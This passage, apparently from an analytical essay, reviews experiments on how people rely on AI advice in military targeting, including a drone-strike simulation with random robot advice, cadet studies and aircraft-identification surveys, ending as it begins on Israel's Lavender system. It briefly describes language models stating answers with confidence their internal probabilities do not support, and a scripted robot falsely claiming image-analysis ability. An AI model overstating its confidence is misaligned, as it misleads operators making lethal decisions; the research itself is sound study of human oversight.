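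This is encouraging for military displays because it concerns what people do after accepting wrong advice, a stage most experiments leave out. But unlike a pilot, who can often reverse a recovery, a targeting operator can't undo a strike. Updated confidence would help the operator in the same way only if the figure changed while the operator could still abort.

Like the physicians who saw coloured lights beside a language model's advice, these pilots may have been better informed rather than more vigilant. The difference hardly matters to a designer as long as the information is accurate, but inaccurate information will most mislead the people who respond to it most sensibly.

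### Combining two opinions

Suppose an operator has studied a vehicle and thinks there is a 70% chance that it is friendly. An aid labels it hostile. Whether the operator should change their mind depends on the aid's confidence, and Bayes' rule gives the answer. The operator's odds in favour of friendly are 70 to 30, or 2.33. The operator divides these by the odds that the aid's label is right:

odds of friendly = (0.70 / 0.30) ÷ (aid's confidence / (1 − aid's confidence))

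| Aid's confidence in "hostile" | Odds of friendly | Combined view |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.33 ÷ 1.5 = 1.56 | 61% friendly |
| 70% | 2.33 ÷ 2.33 = 1 | Even |
| 90% | 2.33 ÷ 9 = 0.26 | 79% hostile |

At 60% the operator should stay with "friendly", and at 90% switch to "hostile". Even at 90%, the operator should hold fire if striking a friendly vehicle is at least four times as bad as letting a hostile one go.

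The calculation assumes that friendly and hostile vehicles are equally common, and that the operator's and the aid's figures both reflect this. If only one vehicle in ten is hostile, the odds that a vehicle is friendly when the aid states 90% confidence are nine times higher, at 2.33 to 1. The combined estimate is then a 70% chance that the vehicle is friendly, the same as the operator's initial estimate. An aid whose figures were right in a test with equal numbers of friends and enemies could therefore mislead operators in a place with few enemies.

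Briefings also change operators' expectations. Bryant describes an experiment in which 28 Canadian reservists patrolled a simulated village and judged whether the people they met were hostile. When their instructions mentioned a general threat, they reported more hostile people. Their success in identifying the real ones did not improve significantly, and their false alarms rose slightly, though this effect was only marginal. If a briefing has made an operator readier to see enemies and the aid's designers have also assumed a high threat, a judgment that combines the operator's view with the aid's counts the same threat twice.

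The other assumption is independence, meaning that once the vehicle's true identity is known, the operator's mistakes don't help predict the aid's. This fails if both rely on the same blurred image. In the extreme case, the aid has already used everything the operator saw, so the estimate should stay at 90% instead of falling to 79%. When the two agree, treating shared evidence as independent leads to overconfidence. A 70% view and a 90% label that both favour "hostile" combine to give about 95% if they are independent, but the estimate should remain 90% if the aid has already used the operator's evidence. The two Patriot batteries that reported the same false missile may have misled their commanders in this way.

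Now suppose labels marked 90% are right only 60% of the time. An operator who calculates correctly from the displayed figure will conclude that the vehicle is 79% likely to be hostile, when the true figure is 39%. In 100 such cases, the operator will call 61 friendly vehicles hostile. Someone who ignored the display and stayed with "friendly" would be wrong 39 times.

In those 61 cases, the operator relied on the machine as much as its stated confidence warranted, so the fault is in the display. A test that recorded only decisions would count the cases as commission errors, which might lead to the operator being retrained. Training the operator to discount all confidence figures would cause new errors once someone had corrected the display.

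Testers can detect a mistake this large fairly easily. Of 20 outputs marked 90%, about 18 should be right. If the 90% figure were accurate, 12 or fewer would be right less than once in 2,000 such tests. Detecting the mistake in the field is harder, because operators often don't learn what they hit, and a system calibrated on one kind of terrain may not be calibrated on another. Testers should check the confidence figures separately in each setting where operators will use them.

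### Confidence expressed in words

Language models make calibration harder because their answers often express confidence through wording instead of a number. "This is a launcher" implies a higher probability than "this may be a launcher", but two operators may understand "may be" differently. A model can also output "this is a launcher" when its internal probabilities for that answer are low.

Part of the reason is how developers train and test models. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average, while admitting uncertainty scores zero. Developers who select models by these scores will favour models that guess. A test that deducted points for wrong answers would change the incentive, just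 as the harm from a wrong strike changes when an operator should fire.

*What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) compared models' internal confidence in their answers with people's confidence in those answers. People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, people estimated accuracy better and became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

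Hedged wording can also change what people decide. In an experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with help from a simulated AI search engine. When its answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and answered more accurately, apparently because they accepted fewer wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "it's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. A targeting system's influence should not depend on such differences in phrasing, which is a good argument for showing a checked reliability or confidence figure beside the words. Later experiments gave West Point cadets high- or low-confidence wording in an aircraft-identification task.

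### Whether explanations help people reject wrong advice

An explanation could help an operator find the flaw in a wrong recommendation, or it could make the recommendation more persuasive. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 308 people in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. But they relied less on wrong answers when the explanation was inconsistent or the answer came with sources. In the dermatology experiment, by contrast, physicians usually gave up a right answer if they thought a source supported the model's wrong one. Whether sources help or harm probably depends on whether they expose a mistake or appear to confirm it.

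*Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) found that greater transparency about how a system reached its advice helped people accept the advice when it was right and reject it when it was wrong. Feedback intended to correct their level of trust did not help them do this, either alone or combined with transparency. This may be because telling people that they have been too trusting does not help them decide when to reject advice.

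Explanations can raise operators' overall accuracy while leading them to accept more errors. Suppose a system gives 80 right recommendations and 20 wrong ones. Without explanations, an operator accepts 64 of the right ones and rejects 10 of the wrong ones, making 74 correct decisions. With explanations, the operator accepts 72 of the right ones but rejects only 7 of the wrong ones, making 79 correct decisions. The operator has become more inclined to accept recommendations (the criterion for objecting rises from 0.42 to 0.83) but hardly any better at spotting errors (sensitivity, d′, rises only from 0.84 to 0.90).

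For a system that allocates supplies, the explanations would probably be an improvement. In a targeting system, they would prevent eight needless objections but lead to three more missed errors, so they would do more harm than good if a missed error were more than about 2.7 times as bad as a needless objection. The same comparison applies when designers add details of the intelligence sources behind a strike recommendation, as researchers did with a replica of an Israeli targeting system.

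## Random advice in a simulated drone strike

Unlike most of the experiments on target-identification aids, *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) gave participants almost no way to judge how often the machine was right. The machine's advice about whom to kill was random, and nobody told participants afterwards whether they or the machine had been right.

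Participants supervised a simulated drone that visited 12 destinations. At each one, they saw eight aerial images of buildings for 650 milliseconds each. Four were marked as enemies and four as civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark and stayed on screen as long as the participant wanted. The participant said which mark it had carried and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. A robot then agreed or disagreed, and the participant answered and rated their confidence again. The robot commented once more before the participant fired a missile or withdrew.

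The robot could not process images of this kind, though it told participants that it could. It agreed with the participant's first answer in half of the trials and disagreed in the other half, regardless of whether that answer was right. It also warned participants that it was fallible and that the decisions were theirs. To make participants take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike. They also told participants that sparing enemies would lead to civilian deaths, so they could not avoid harm by never firing.

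The first experiment tested 135 undergraduates with a humanoid robot that was either in the room or projected on a screen. The robot's physical presence made no significant difference to their decisions. The second experiment tested 423 American adults online.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
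| Final answers that were right after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Decisions to fire or withdraw that went against the first answer after the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

The fall in accuracy applies only to trials in which the robot disagreed. When it agreed, participants kept their answer at least about 98% of the time, so accuracy over all trials must have fallen to roughly 63% in the first experiment and 53% in the second. Agreement raised participants' confidence by about 16 points on average, even though the robot's advice was random.

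The humanoid robot was talkative and thanked people who changed their minds, so some participants may have reversed their answers to please it. The second experiment suggests that few of the reversals happened for this reason. Participants reversed 67.9% of their answers when the humanoid disagreed, and 65.1% when a plain machine disagreed through a text box.

### How often people reversed right answers

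The published averages make it possible to work out whether participants could tell good disagreements from bad ones. Let x be the share of right first answers that participants in Experiment 1 reversed after a disagreement, and y the share of wrong ones. If first answers were as accurate in these trials as in the whole experiment, then:

0.721x + 0.279y = 0.583

0.721(1 − x) + 0.279y = 0.538

The first equation counts all reversals. The second counts the right final answers, which are the right initial answers that participants kept plus the wrong ones they reversed. Subtracting the second from the first gives x ≈ 0.53, and then y ≈ 0.72, so participants reversed about 53% of their right initial answers and 72% of their wrong ones.

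Holbrook and colleagues do not report these two figures, which are derived from the averages. The figures give a ratio of 2.2, which fits the paper's statistical model, where the odds of a reversal were about 2.3 times higher after a wrong first answer. The same equations fail for Experiment 2, where they imply that participants reversed right answers more often than wrong ones. The paper's model shows the opposite, so either the assumption of equal accuracy or one of the averages must be wrong for that experiment.

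In 1,000 disagreements, participants in Experiment 1 would have corrected 200 mistakes and made 383 new ones. They could somewhat tell right advice from wrong, but not well enough to offset how often they deferred. In signal detection terms, with rejecting wrong advice counted as a hit, their sensitivity (d′) was about 0.50 and their criterion (c) about 0.33. They would have broken even if they had corrected the same 200 mistakes but reversed only 28% of their right answers.

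They would have done even better by ignoring the robot. Its advice was random, so its disagreement was no evidence against their first answer, which was still right 72% of the time. Since there were only two possible answers, the robot was right in the other 28% of disagreements.

### Whether the participants trusted the robot too much

In a Communications of the ACM column, Holbrook's co-author Alan Wagner and his colleagues define overtrust as misunderstanding a risk by underestimating the loss if the robot fails, the chance that it will fail, or both. Participants in Experiment 2 fit this definition. They rated the robot's ability at the task at an average of 3.78 on a five-point scale and their own at 2.85, although they were right 65% of the time and the robot 50%.

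But a mistaken belief can still be reasonable. The robot had described itself as built for the task, and the participants had seen each mark for less than a second. Those who reversed their answers in Experiment 1 had started with an average confidence of 49, compared with 66 for those who kept theirs. Deferring usually makes sense when you are unsure of your own answer and believe your adviser is better at the task.

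Holbrook and colleagues point out that participants might have inferred that the robot was faulty from how often it disagreed. This is harder than it sounds. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, give the rate at which two independent judges will agree on a question with two possible answers:

agreement rate = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

A participant who is right 72% of the time will agree with a random adviser in 50% of trials and with an adviser that is right 90% of the time in about 68%. Over 12 trials, that is an average of six agreements with the random adviser and about eight with the accurate one. Exactly six agreements would be only weak evidence that the adviser is random, because that result is only about 2.2 times as likely with the random adviser as with the accurate one. Participants also did not have all of this evidence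 until after the last trial.

The inference also requires participants to know that their own answers are better than chance. If a is 50%, the agreement rate is 50% however good the adviser is. Holbrook's participants received no feedback on how well they were doing. Pescetelli and Yeung found that people without feedback could still tell better advisers from worse ones in a dot-counting task. But they propose that people learn most from disagreements on answers they feel sure of, and Holbrook's participants had few such disagreements.

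The other reply is that people should have been more careful because the stakes were lethal. High stakes are a good reason to look again, but the participants had nothing left to look at. High stakes by themselves also don't change which answer is more likely to be right. They would favour withdrawing if killing civilians were much worse than sparing enemies, but the researchers had told participants that sparing enemies would kill civilians too. Even so, participants leaned towards caution, and were less willing to change from "civilian" to "enemy" than the other way round.

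The experiments show that people trusted an unfamiliar robot too much and made worse decisions as a result. They are weaker evidence of automation bias, because the only evidence against the robot was the participant's memory of a brief image. A better test of overtrust would vary the robot's real accuracy and tell participants what it was. It would be hard to justify reversing 60% of one's answers to match a robot known to be guessing.

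Evacuation experiments come closer to automation bias because participants could see evidence against a robot's directions. The column in Communications of the ACM describes a study in which smoke filled a hallway and a robot directed people away from the route they had entered by, contradicting a standard exit sign. Of the participants, 95% followed the robot or stayed beside it, and some followed it even after a staff member had told them it was broken. The figure probably overstates how many people accepted the robot's directions, because it includes those who only stayed beside it. UC Merced, Holbrook's university, describes later virtual-reality simulations in which people followed robots past clearly marked exits. In one, more than half of the participants delayed leaving because a robot told them to stay.

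Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see a recommendation, or showing it only when they ask for it. Their own results give some reason to doubt the first idea, because participants had committed to an answer, with no time limit, before hearing from the robot and still reversed most of the answers it disputed. Deliberation may help more when people have evidence to consider.

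### A robot adviser among US cadets

Holbrook's samples were not military, and the participants had known the robot for only a few minutes. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied 62 US military cadets who had worked with an adviser for three months in a course on military strategy. The adviser was a humanoid robot for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21. Both the robot and human advisers helped with intelligence gathering, target validation and threat analysis in a command-and-control simulation.

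The cadets then had to choose who would die in a hypothetical war. Their five options ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers to save all the civilians, which would kill about 6 million people, to sacrificing all the civilians to save all the soldiers, which would kill about 4 million. They first chose without advice. The adviser then recommended, in writing, minimising total deaths, and they chose again. Finally, it recommended the opposite, minimising civilian deaths, and they chose a third time.

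After the first recommendation, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot adviser (49%) and 10 of the 21 with a human adviser (48%) changed their choice. After the second, 28 of these 30 cadets changed again, and 16 of the 30 ended with their original choice. Across the whole group, every cadet who changed after the second recommendation moved towards protecting civilians.

Tossell and colleagues conclude that robots can influence moral decisions as effectively as people can. The results are consistent with that, but the groups were small, and a 95% confidence interval for the difference between 49% and 48% runs from about 25 percentage points in favour of the human adviser to 27 in favour of the robot. No group answered three times without advice, so some cadets may have changed their minds only because they were asked repeatedly. Everyone also received the recommendations in the same order, so the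 study can't distinguish following the second recommendation from reversing the effect of the first.

The cadets' explanations suggest that few of them simply obeyed. Statements that they were just following the adviser never made up more than 8% of responses. One cadet wrote "I do not trust the morals of a computer", and another, who had worked with the human adviser, could not remember who that was. Many of those who changed their minds gave the adviser's reason, that fewer people would die, as their own. A recommendation that includes an argument can persuade people who don't particularly trust its source.

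Changing an answer was not in itself a mistake, because the dilemma asks cadets to weigh soldiers' lives against civilians' and has no agreed answer. The study therefore measures the adviser's influence but can't show automation bias. A test for that bias would need an adviser that gets a checkable fact wrong, such as the number of deaths under one option.

### Australian cadets and wrong labels

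*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, reports a test with checkable facts that found almost no deference. In the test, 81 officer cadets at the Australian Defence Force Academy in Canberra acted as gunners protecting a reconnaissance team. Each watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger appeared and produced either a weapon or a harmless object, such as a phone or camera. The cadets had orders to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had labels like those of Athena AI, a commercial system that marks and classifies objects on a screen. Some labels were wrong, and the researchers had warned the cadets that this could happen.

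*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account. The first 54 cadets watched clear footage, and the labels had no significant effect on whether they made the right decision. The researchers suspected that the cadets could see too well to need help, so they darkened and blurred the footage for another 27, but the labels still had no significant effect.

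The figures derived from Holbrook's first experiment allow a rough comparison. The table shows the share of correct decisions with each kind of advice. For Holbrook's students, "no advice" means their first answers.

| | No advice | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students with the robot (derived) | 72% | 92% | 34% |
| Australian cadets, clear footage | 78% | 79% | 76% |
| Australian cadets, blurred footage | 67% | 69% | 72% |

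The Australian paper presents its figures as results for one of its two series of clips, but their averages match its totals for both series combined. The samples are too small to exclude a modest effect. A rough 95% confidence interval for the gap between right and wrong labels runs from −5 to 11 percentage points with clear footage, and from −15 to 9 with blurred footage. Both intervals are far below the 58-point gap among Holbrook's students.

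The Australian experiment used as many wrong labels as right ones, so its labels were as worthless as the robot's advice, which was also right about half the time. Ignoring the labels was therefore sensible and should not be called algorithm aversion, a term that better fits what researchers found among Israeli personnel.

Dobos and colleagues suggest that the warning about wrong labels may have led cadets to discount them, or that people prefer what they can see for themselves. The warning can't be the whole explanation, since Holbrook's robot also said it was fallible and people still deferred to it. A more likely reason is that the cadets could compare each label with the object on the screen, while Holbrook's students had no way to notice a mistake. Many cadets said they stopped trusting the labels after noticing the first mistake. But the experiments also differed in their participants,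 their tasks and the form of the advice, so only a test that varied how long the evidence stayed visible could show whether this is the reason.

The blurred footage was a step towards such a test, and the cadets' reports suggest that blurring had some effect. About half said that correct labels had not affected their decision when the footage was clear, and fewer said that labels had made no difference when it was blurred. But these reports are weak evidence of how the labels affected their decisions, because cadets tended to call a label helpful when it agreed with them and unhelpful when it didn't, whether or not it was right.

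The cadets' confidence in their own eyes also led to mistakes. In one series of clips, the stranger took out either a rifle or an oddly shaped camera. For clear footage of a stranger in military clothing, the paper's model estimates a 94% chance of a right decision with the rifle but only 32% with the camera, which means the cadets usually shot the person holding the camera. This result is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of them elsewhere as hesitant to fire. A correct label might have prevented many of these shootings, but the model provides no evidence that it did. However, the model estimates only the average effect of labels within each series, so it could miss a benefit limited to the camera clips.

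Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues recommend that future experiments use labels that are right 80% of the time, with random errors. Cadets who misjudge an unfamiliar object would then have a reason to consider the label, and researchers could test whether cadets still notice wrong labels.

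## Aircraft identification by West Point cadets and the public

Holbrook's students and the Australian cadets had different tasks, so comparing them can't show whether military people treat advice differently from civilians. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn have given the same task to the public and to military cadets. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; final journal version 2024), they tested about 9,000 adults in 2022, roughly 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy.

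Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They began with five practice rounds, which had no time limit and gave immediate feedback. Ten real rounds followed, with either 10 or 7 seconds to answer. In the first five of these, the picture was partly obscured but still showed enough to identify the aircraft. The last five were harder, and one of the three features could be completely hidden.

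After giving their first answer, participants saw a message with an identification from a team member, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. They also read that this adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" for the conditions, or was "still undergoing testing". The message repeated their first answer, which they could keep or change. The sample message in the appendix apparently doesn't show the aircraft again, so participants may have had to judge the advice from memory. In about one in nine rounds, they received no advice and could not change their answer.

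The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, so it was right about half the time, whether it came from a person or an algorithm and however thoroughly the adviser was said to have been tested. Like the robot's advice in Holbrook's experiments, it gave no information about which of two answers was correct, but participants had no way of knowing that at the start.

### A little knowledge of AI

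Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew nothing about AI to be wary of it, people who knew a little to rely on it too much, and people who knew a lot to use it more appropriately. They based this prediction on the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with little knowledge of a subject overestimate how well they understand it. They gave each participant an AI background score from 0 to 1, which combined two quiz questions, exposure to news and conversation about AI, and experience with programming and AI applications.

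The results followed the predicted curve. In Horowitz and Kahn's statistical model, people with the lowest background score changed their answer after AI advice 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% for people with a middle score and fell to 16% for those with the highest. For familiarity with AI, one part of the score, the rate rose more steeply, from 19% to 29%, then fell to 22%.

The fall at the highest scores is less certain than it looks. The model's coefficients imply that 16% is the prediction for a score of 1, but nobody scored above 0.9. At 0.9 the model predicts about 19%, almost the same as for people with no background. Only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions correctly, so very few knew much about AI.

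A bigger problem is that the curve counts every change of answer after AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong, so it includes changes that corrected a mistake. The people in the middle of the curve deferred more often, but the curve can't show that they made more errors as a result, so calling it an automation bias curve overstates the result.

A more useful analysis in the appendix looks only at changes that turned a wrong answer into a right one or the reverse. Among people who had done badly during practice, the share of these changes that were corrections rose from about 50% for those with the least AI background to nearly 70% for those with the most. Those with more AI background may have been better at judging when to defer, but they may also have had more wrong answers to correct. However, RealKM's *AI is changing the Dunning-Kruger Effect* (2025) describes a later paper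 in which people with higher AI literacy were more likely to overestimate their own competence.

Participants who were better at the task changed their answers less often after AI advice. Those who got every practice round right did so 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right. The description of the AI's testing mainly influenced people who already trusted AI more than average. They changed their answers substantially more often when told the algorithm was well tested than when told it was still in testing. Publishing good test results for a new system may therefore have little effect on the operators who most distrust it.

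### How the cadets compared

The cadets were all taking a compulsory course in international relations. The course director emailed 529 of them, and 236 (45%) completed the survey for a bonus worth 0.1% of the course's points. Because the course is compulsory, the invitation reached cadets in every field of study, but those who took part may have been more conscientious or more interested in AI than the rest.

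Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with the 702 people in the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The two groups had almost the same average age, but 57% of the civilians were women, compared with 28% of the cadets. The cadets also had a much higher average AI background score (0.41 versus 0.25).

In the easier rounds, civilians followed wrong AI advice in 9.0% of trials and cadets in 3.9%. Yet the cadets scored slightly higher on a questionnaire about trust in AI, averaging 0.61 compared with the civilians' 0.59. They were also more enthusiastic about AI's benefits, but more of them disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people. Among civilians, more agreed than disagreed.

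The cadets also responded more than the civilians did to how well tested an adviser was. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as having completed extensive testing and 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. The civilians' rates were 11.7% and 11.4%. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made almost no difference to the cadets.

Kahn and colleagues interpret this as better-calibrated trust. In a real unit, a system's testing record is a good reason to rely on it more or less. But in the experiment, the supposedly well-tested advice was no more accurate than the rest, so the cadets gained nothing by following it more often. Like the pilots in the icing experiment, they used information about reliability, but the cadet experiment could not test whether their reliance matched the advisers' actual reliability.

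The paper also gives conflicting figures for how often people changed their answers. Its text reports overall rates of 11.6% for civilians and 6.5% for cadets, but its tables show 23% and 14%. The tables leave out the rounds without advice, but including them would lower the rates only to about 20% and 12%. The tables are probably closer to the truth for ordinary changes of answer, since Horowitz and Kahn's full sample also had a rate of 23%. The rates of 8.5% and 4.6% come from the text, so they may be too low. If both are wrong by the same proportion, the cadets would still have responded to the adviser's testing record.

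### Three ways to count the same errors

Civilians followed wrong AI advice in 9.0% of all trials (143 of 1,592), and cadets in 3.9% (20 of 516). Kahn and colleagues also report modelled rates of 18.2% for civilians and 8.3% for cadets. These are about twice as high because the model excludes trials in which the AI was right, when nobody could have followed wrong advice. If the AI was wrong in half of the trials, the counts give 18% for civilians (143 of 796) and 8% for cadets (20 of 258).

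The modelled rates are better estimates of how often people follow wrong advice when they receive it, but they include trials in which the AI agreed with a wrong answer the participant had already chosen. In those trials, the AI didn't change the participant's mind. A stricter rate would include only trials in which the participant started with the right answer, as Goddard's count of negative consultations does.

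Kahn and colleagues write that they restricted the first pair of rates to advice that contradicted the participant's first answer, but the published totals of 1,592 trials for civilians and 516 for cadets seem too high for that. The civilians completed 3,510 easier rounds and the cadets 1,180. AI advice should have appeared in four out of nine of these, or about 1,560 and 524 rounds, which is close to the published totals. Because the advice was correct in a random half of trials, it should have contradicted only about half of the first answers, however accurate those answers were, leaving roughly 780 trials for civilians and 262 for cadets.

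The published totals more likely come from every easier round with AI advice than from contradicted answers in all ten rounds. According to the paper, the analysis left out the harder rounds. The second explanation would also mean that the civilians changed their answers in only about 7% of all rounds with AI advice, well below either published rate.

### The "algorithm aversion" figure

This matters most for the paper's finding on algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues report aversion in 45.1% of the civilians' trials and 44.4% of the cadets', counting trials in which the AI was right and the participant did not switch to its answer. They conclude that cadets were less prone to automation bias than civilians but just as averse to algorithms.

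If the totals include every easier round with AI advice, anyone who chose the right answer, received matching AI advice and kept that answer counts as averse. Because the AI was right half the time, a participant who identified every aircraft correctly and never changed an answer would count as averse in half of the trials. The published rates of 44–45% may therefore mainly reflect the AI's 50% accuracy and how seldom people changed their answers.

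Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer. But a participant who agrees with the AI may feel no distrust and no need to choose between its answer and their own.

The second and third rows of the table are estimates of the rates without these cases. The second assumes that the AI was right in exactly half of the trials. The third also assumes that first answers in the easier rounds were as accurate as answers during practice, when civilians were right 52% of the time and cadets 77%. Only the first row contains published figures.

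| Trials counted | Civilians followed wrong advice | Cadets followed wrong advice | Civilians did not switch to right advice | Cadets did not switch to right advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% | 45.1% | 44.4% |
| Only rounds with the relevant kind of advice | 18% | 8% | 90% | 89% |
| Only rounds where that advice contradicted the first answer | 35% | 10% | 80% | 51% |

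On these assumptions, the cadets were better than the civilians at both accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice. The cadets switched to the AI's answer in about 29 of the trials in which it was right, or 11%, compared with about 10% for the civilians. But the cadets had fewer wrong answers to correct, so they must have corrected a larger share of them. Kahn and colleagues had predicted that cadets would be less averse to algorithms and concluded that their results did not support this, but the coding may have hidden evidence for the prediction.

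The estimates in the third row are rough. They imply that civilians followed wrong advice more readily than right advice, which is hard to believe. If the civilians' first answers were right 65% of the time instead of 52%, they would have followed both kinds of advice equally often, in about 28% of disagreements. The cadets' figure is based on only about 59 disagreements in which the AI was right. If the cadets' first answers were right 65% to 85% of the time, they would have accepted between 32% and 75% of the AI's right advice, still more than the civilians. The researchers could resolve this uncertainty by publishing how often each group's first answer was right in the trials they analysed.

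Even the corrected figures would not show that refusing the AI's advice was a mistake, because a cadet who is right 77% of the time does best to ignore advice that is right half the time. Refusing it was therefore not strictly algorithm aversion. But the cadets could not have known how poor the advice was, so their choice should be judged by whether they had good reason to expect better. They probably did for an algorithm with extensive testing, but this is less clear for one still in testing.

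### Whether training explains the difference

Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) reports that West Point's efforts to teach cadets about AI "seemed to work". Kahn and colleagues are more cautious. They think the cadets' training in decision-making and AI probably helped, but say they cannot prove it, because nobody assigned some cadets to the training and others to go without, and the cadets and the public differed in several other ways that could have produced the same result.

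The most important of these is skill at the task. With two possible answers, the civilians' practice score of 52% is about what guessing would produce. The standard deviation of their scores was 0.25, barely above the 0.22 expected if they had guessed every answer. Many of them probably couldn't use the guide to identify the aircraft, or didn't try. People who couldn't interpret the evidence on the screen had nothing better to go on than an adviser said to have had extensive testing. Much of what the paper counts as automation bias among civilians may therefore have been reasonable deference by people who were guessing.

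Kahn and colleagues partly address this by adjusting for practice scores, as well as age, sex, AI background and attitudes to AI. After these adjustments, the cadets' odds of following wrong advice were still 61% lower than the civilians' (95% confidence interval: 19% to 81% lower). The 2022 results also suggest that skill has only a modest effect. In that survey, each extra practice round that participants got right was associated with a drop of about 1.1 percentage points in how often they changed their answer after AI advice. The cadets got about 1.25 more rounds right on average, which would explain only 1.4 points of the nine-point gap between the groups in the paper's tables.

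But five practice rounds are a poor measure of skill, especially among people who are guessing. Someone who guesses has about a 19% chance of getting at least four out of five right. Adjusting for the practice score would treat a lucky guesser as equal in skill to a cadet who knew the aircraft. It would also make skill look less important in the 2022 survey than it was. A longer practice session, or a comparison limited to civilians who had learned the task, would account for skill better than a statistical adjustment.

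The results also give little support to the idea that training might work because cadets who know more about AI are better at spotting its mistakes. In the model, participants' AI background had almost no relationship with whether they followed wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets are further along Horowitz and Kahn's curve, past the point where a little knowledge leads to overreliance. The raw averages support this, since deference peaks at a background score of about 0.22 and the cadets average 0.41. But the coefficients in Horowitz and Kahn's model put the peak at about 0.42, almost exactly the cadets' average. The comparison is approximate because the researchers changed how they calculated the score for the later study.

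The cadets may have done better than the civilians for reasons unrelated to AI. They may have been more used to sticking to a decision under time pressure, or taken a task about military aircraft more seriously. Nationality could also matter, since the civilians came from nine countries and the model does not adjust for country. If the cadets did better because of how the academy selects applicants, giving other soldiers the same lessons won't reproduce the result.

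### The three-year gap

The civilians took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time far more people had used AI. Kahn and colleagues think the comparison is still fair for three reasons. First, identifying an aircraft from its wings and tail is no easier or harder than it was in 2022. Second, they doubt that the average person's understanding of AI has changed much, particularly outside the United States. Third, they see the cadets' training as the most important difference between the groups, and the age of the civilian survey doesn't affect that. They add that even if the public has learned a little about AI, it would still know little, so they would expect similar results today.

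The first reason is sound but incomplete, because the experiment measures how people respond to advice as well as whether they can identify aircraft. The second is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that some of the cadets' higher AI scores are "undoubtedly" due to greater exposure to AI tools since 2022. If the cadets changed over those three years, civilians of the same age and education probably did too. The third depends on the disputed assumption that training is what distinguishes the groups.

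The curve predicts that people who move from no knowledge of AI to a little will defer more often, so a new civilian survey might find a wider gap between the public and the cadets. But three years of seeing chatbots make mistakes may have made people more sceptical. Testing civilians and cadets in the same month would remove this uncertainty and take fairly little effort, since the survey took cadets a median of 12 minutes.

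Testing the effect of training would require a different comparison, such as randomly assigning some cadets to take the relevant course before the experiment and others to take it afterwards. Skitka's work suggests that the content of the course would matter, since telling students to check the aid helped less than explaining the errors they were likely to make. Running the test with other ranks and services would also be useful. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

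Even a well-designed trial of this kind would cover only commission errors. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment could not test for omission errors, since participants could not revise their answer when they received no advice. This limitation matters for any claim about training because Skitka's training reduced only commission errors.

### Earlier tests of military personnel

Kahn and colleagues' claim to provide the first experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population is too broad. In *Effects of Cue Reliability, Realism, and Interactivity on Biases of Attention*, Yeh and Wickens (2000) had 16 military personnel search for camouflaged targets using cues of varying reliability, and examined how much attention and trust the participants gave the cues. Two years later, Daly tested Air Force students and cadets, although he measured only how much advice they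 accepted, whether right or wrong. Goddard's review of automation bias also included three military studies.

Kahn and colleagues compared military participants with civilians on an identical task, which none of these earlier experiments did, and had far more participants than Yeh and Wickens or Daly. They also randomly varied whether each piece of advice was right and whether it came from a person or a machine, so other researchers can use their design to separate a dislike of algorithms from a reluctance to take anyone's advice.

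The aircraft identification results may not hold for people choosing targets in a more realistic system. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) describes two experiments in which a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real targeting system. The researchers found strong evidence of algorithm aversion.

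## A replica of an Israeli targeting system

The Israeli experiments followed press reports that officers in Gaza had done almost the opposite, approving a machine's targets after barely looking at them. In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call described Lavender, software that they said marked people as suspected militants. One source, quoted in the passage reproduced by Longreads (2024), said they normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the person was male. According to the article, officers did not have to examine the raw intelligence or find out why Lavender had chosen someone, although the army knew that about 10% of Lavender's choices were errors.

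### What each source could know

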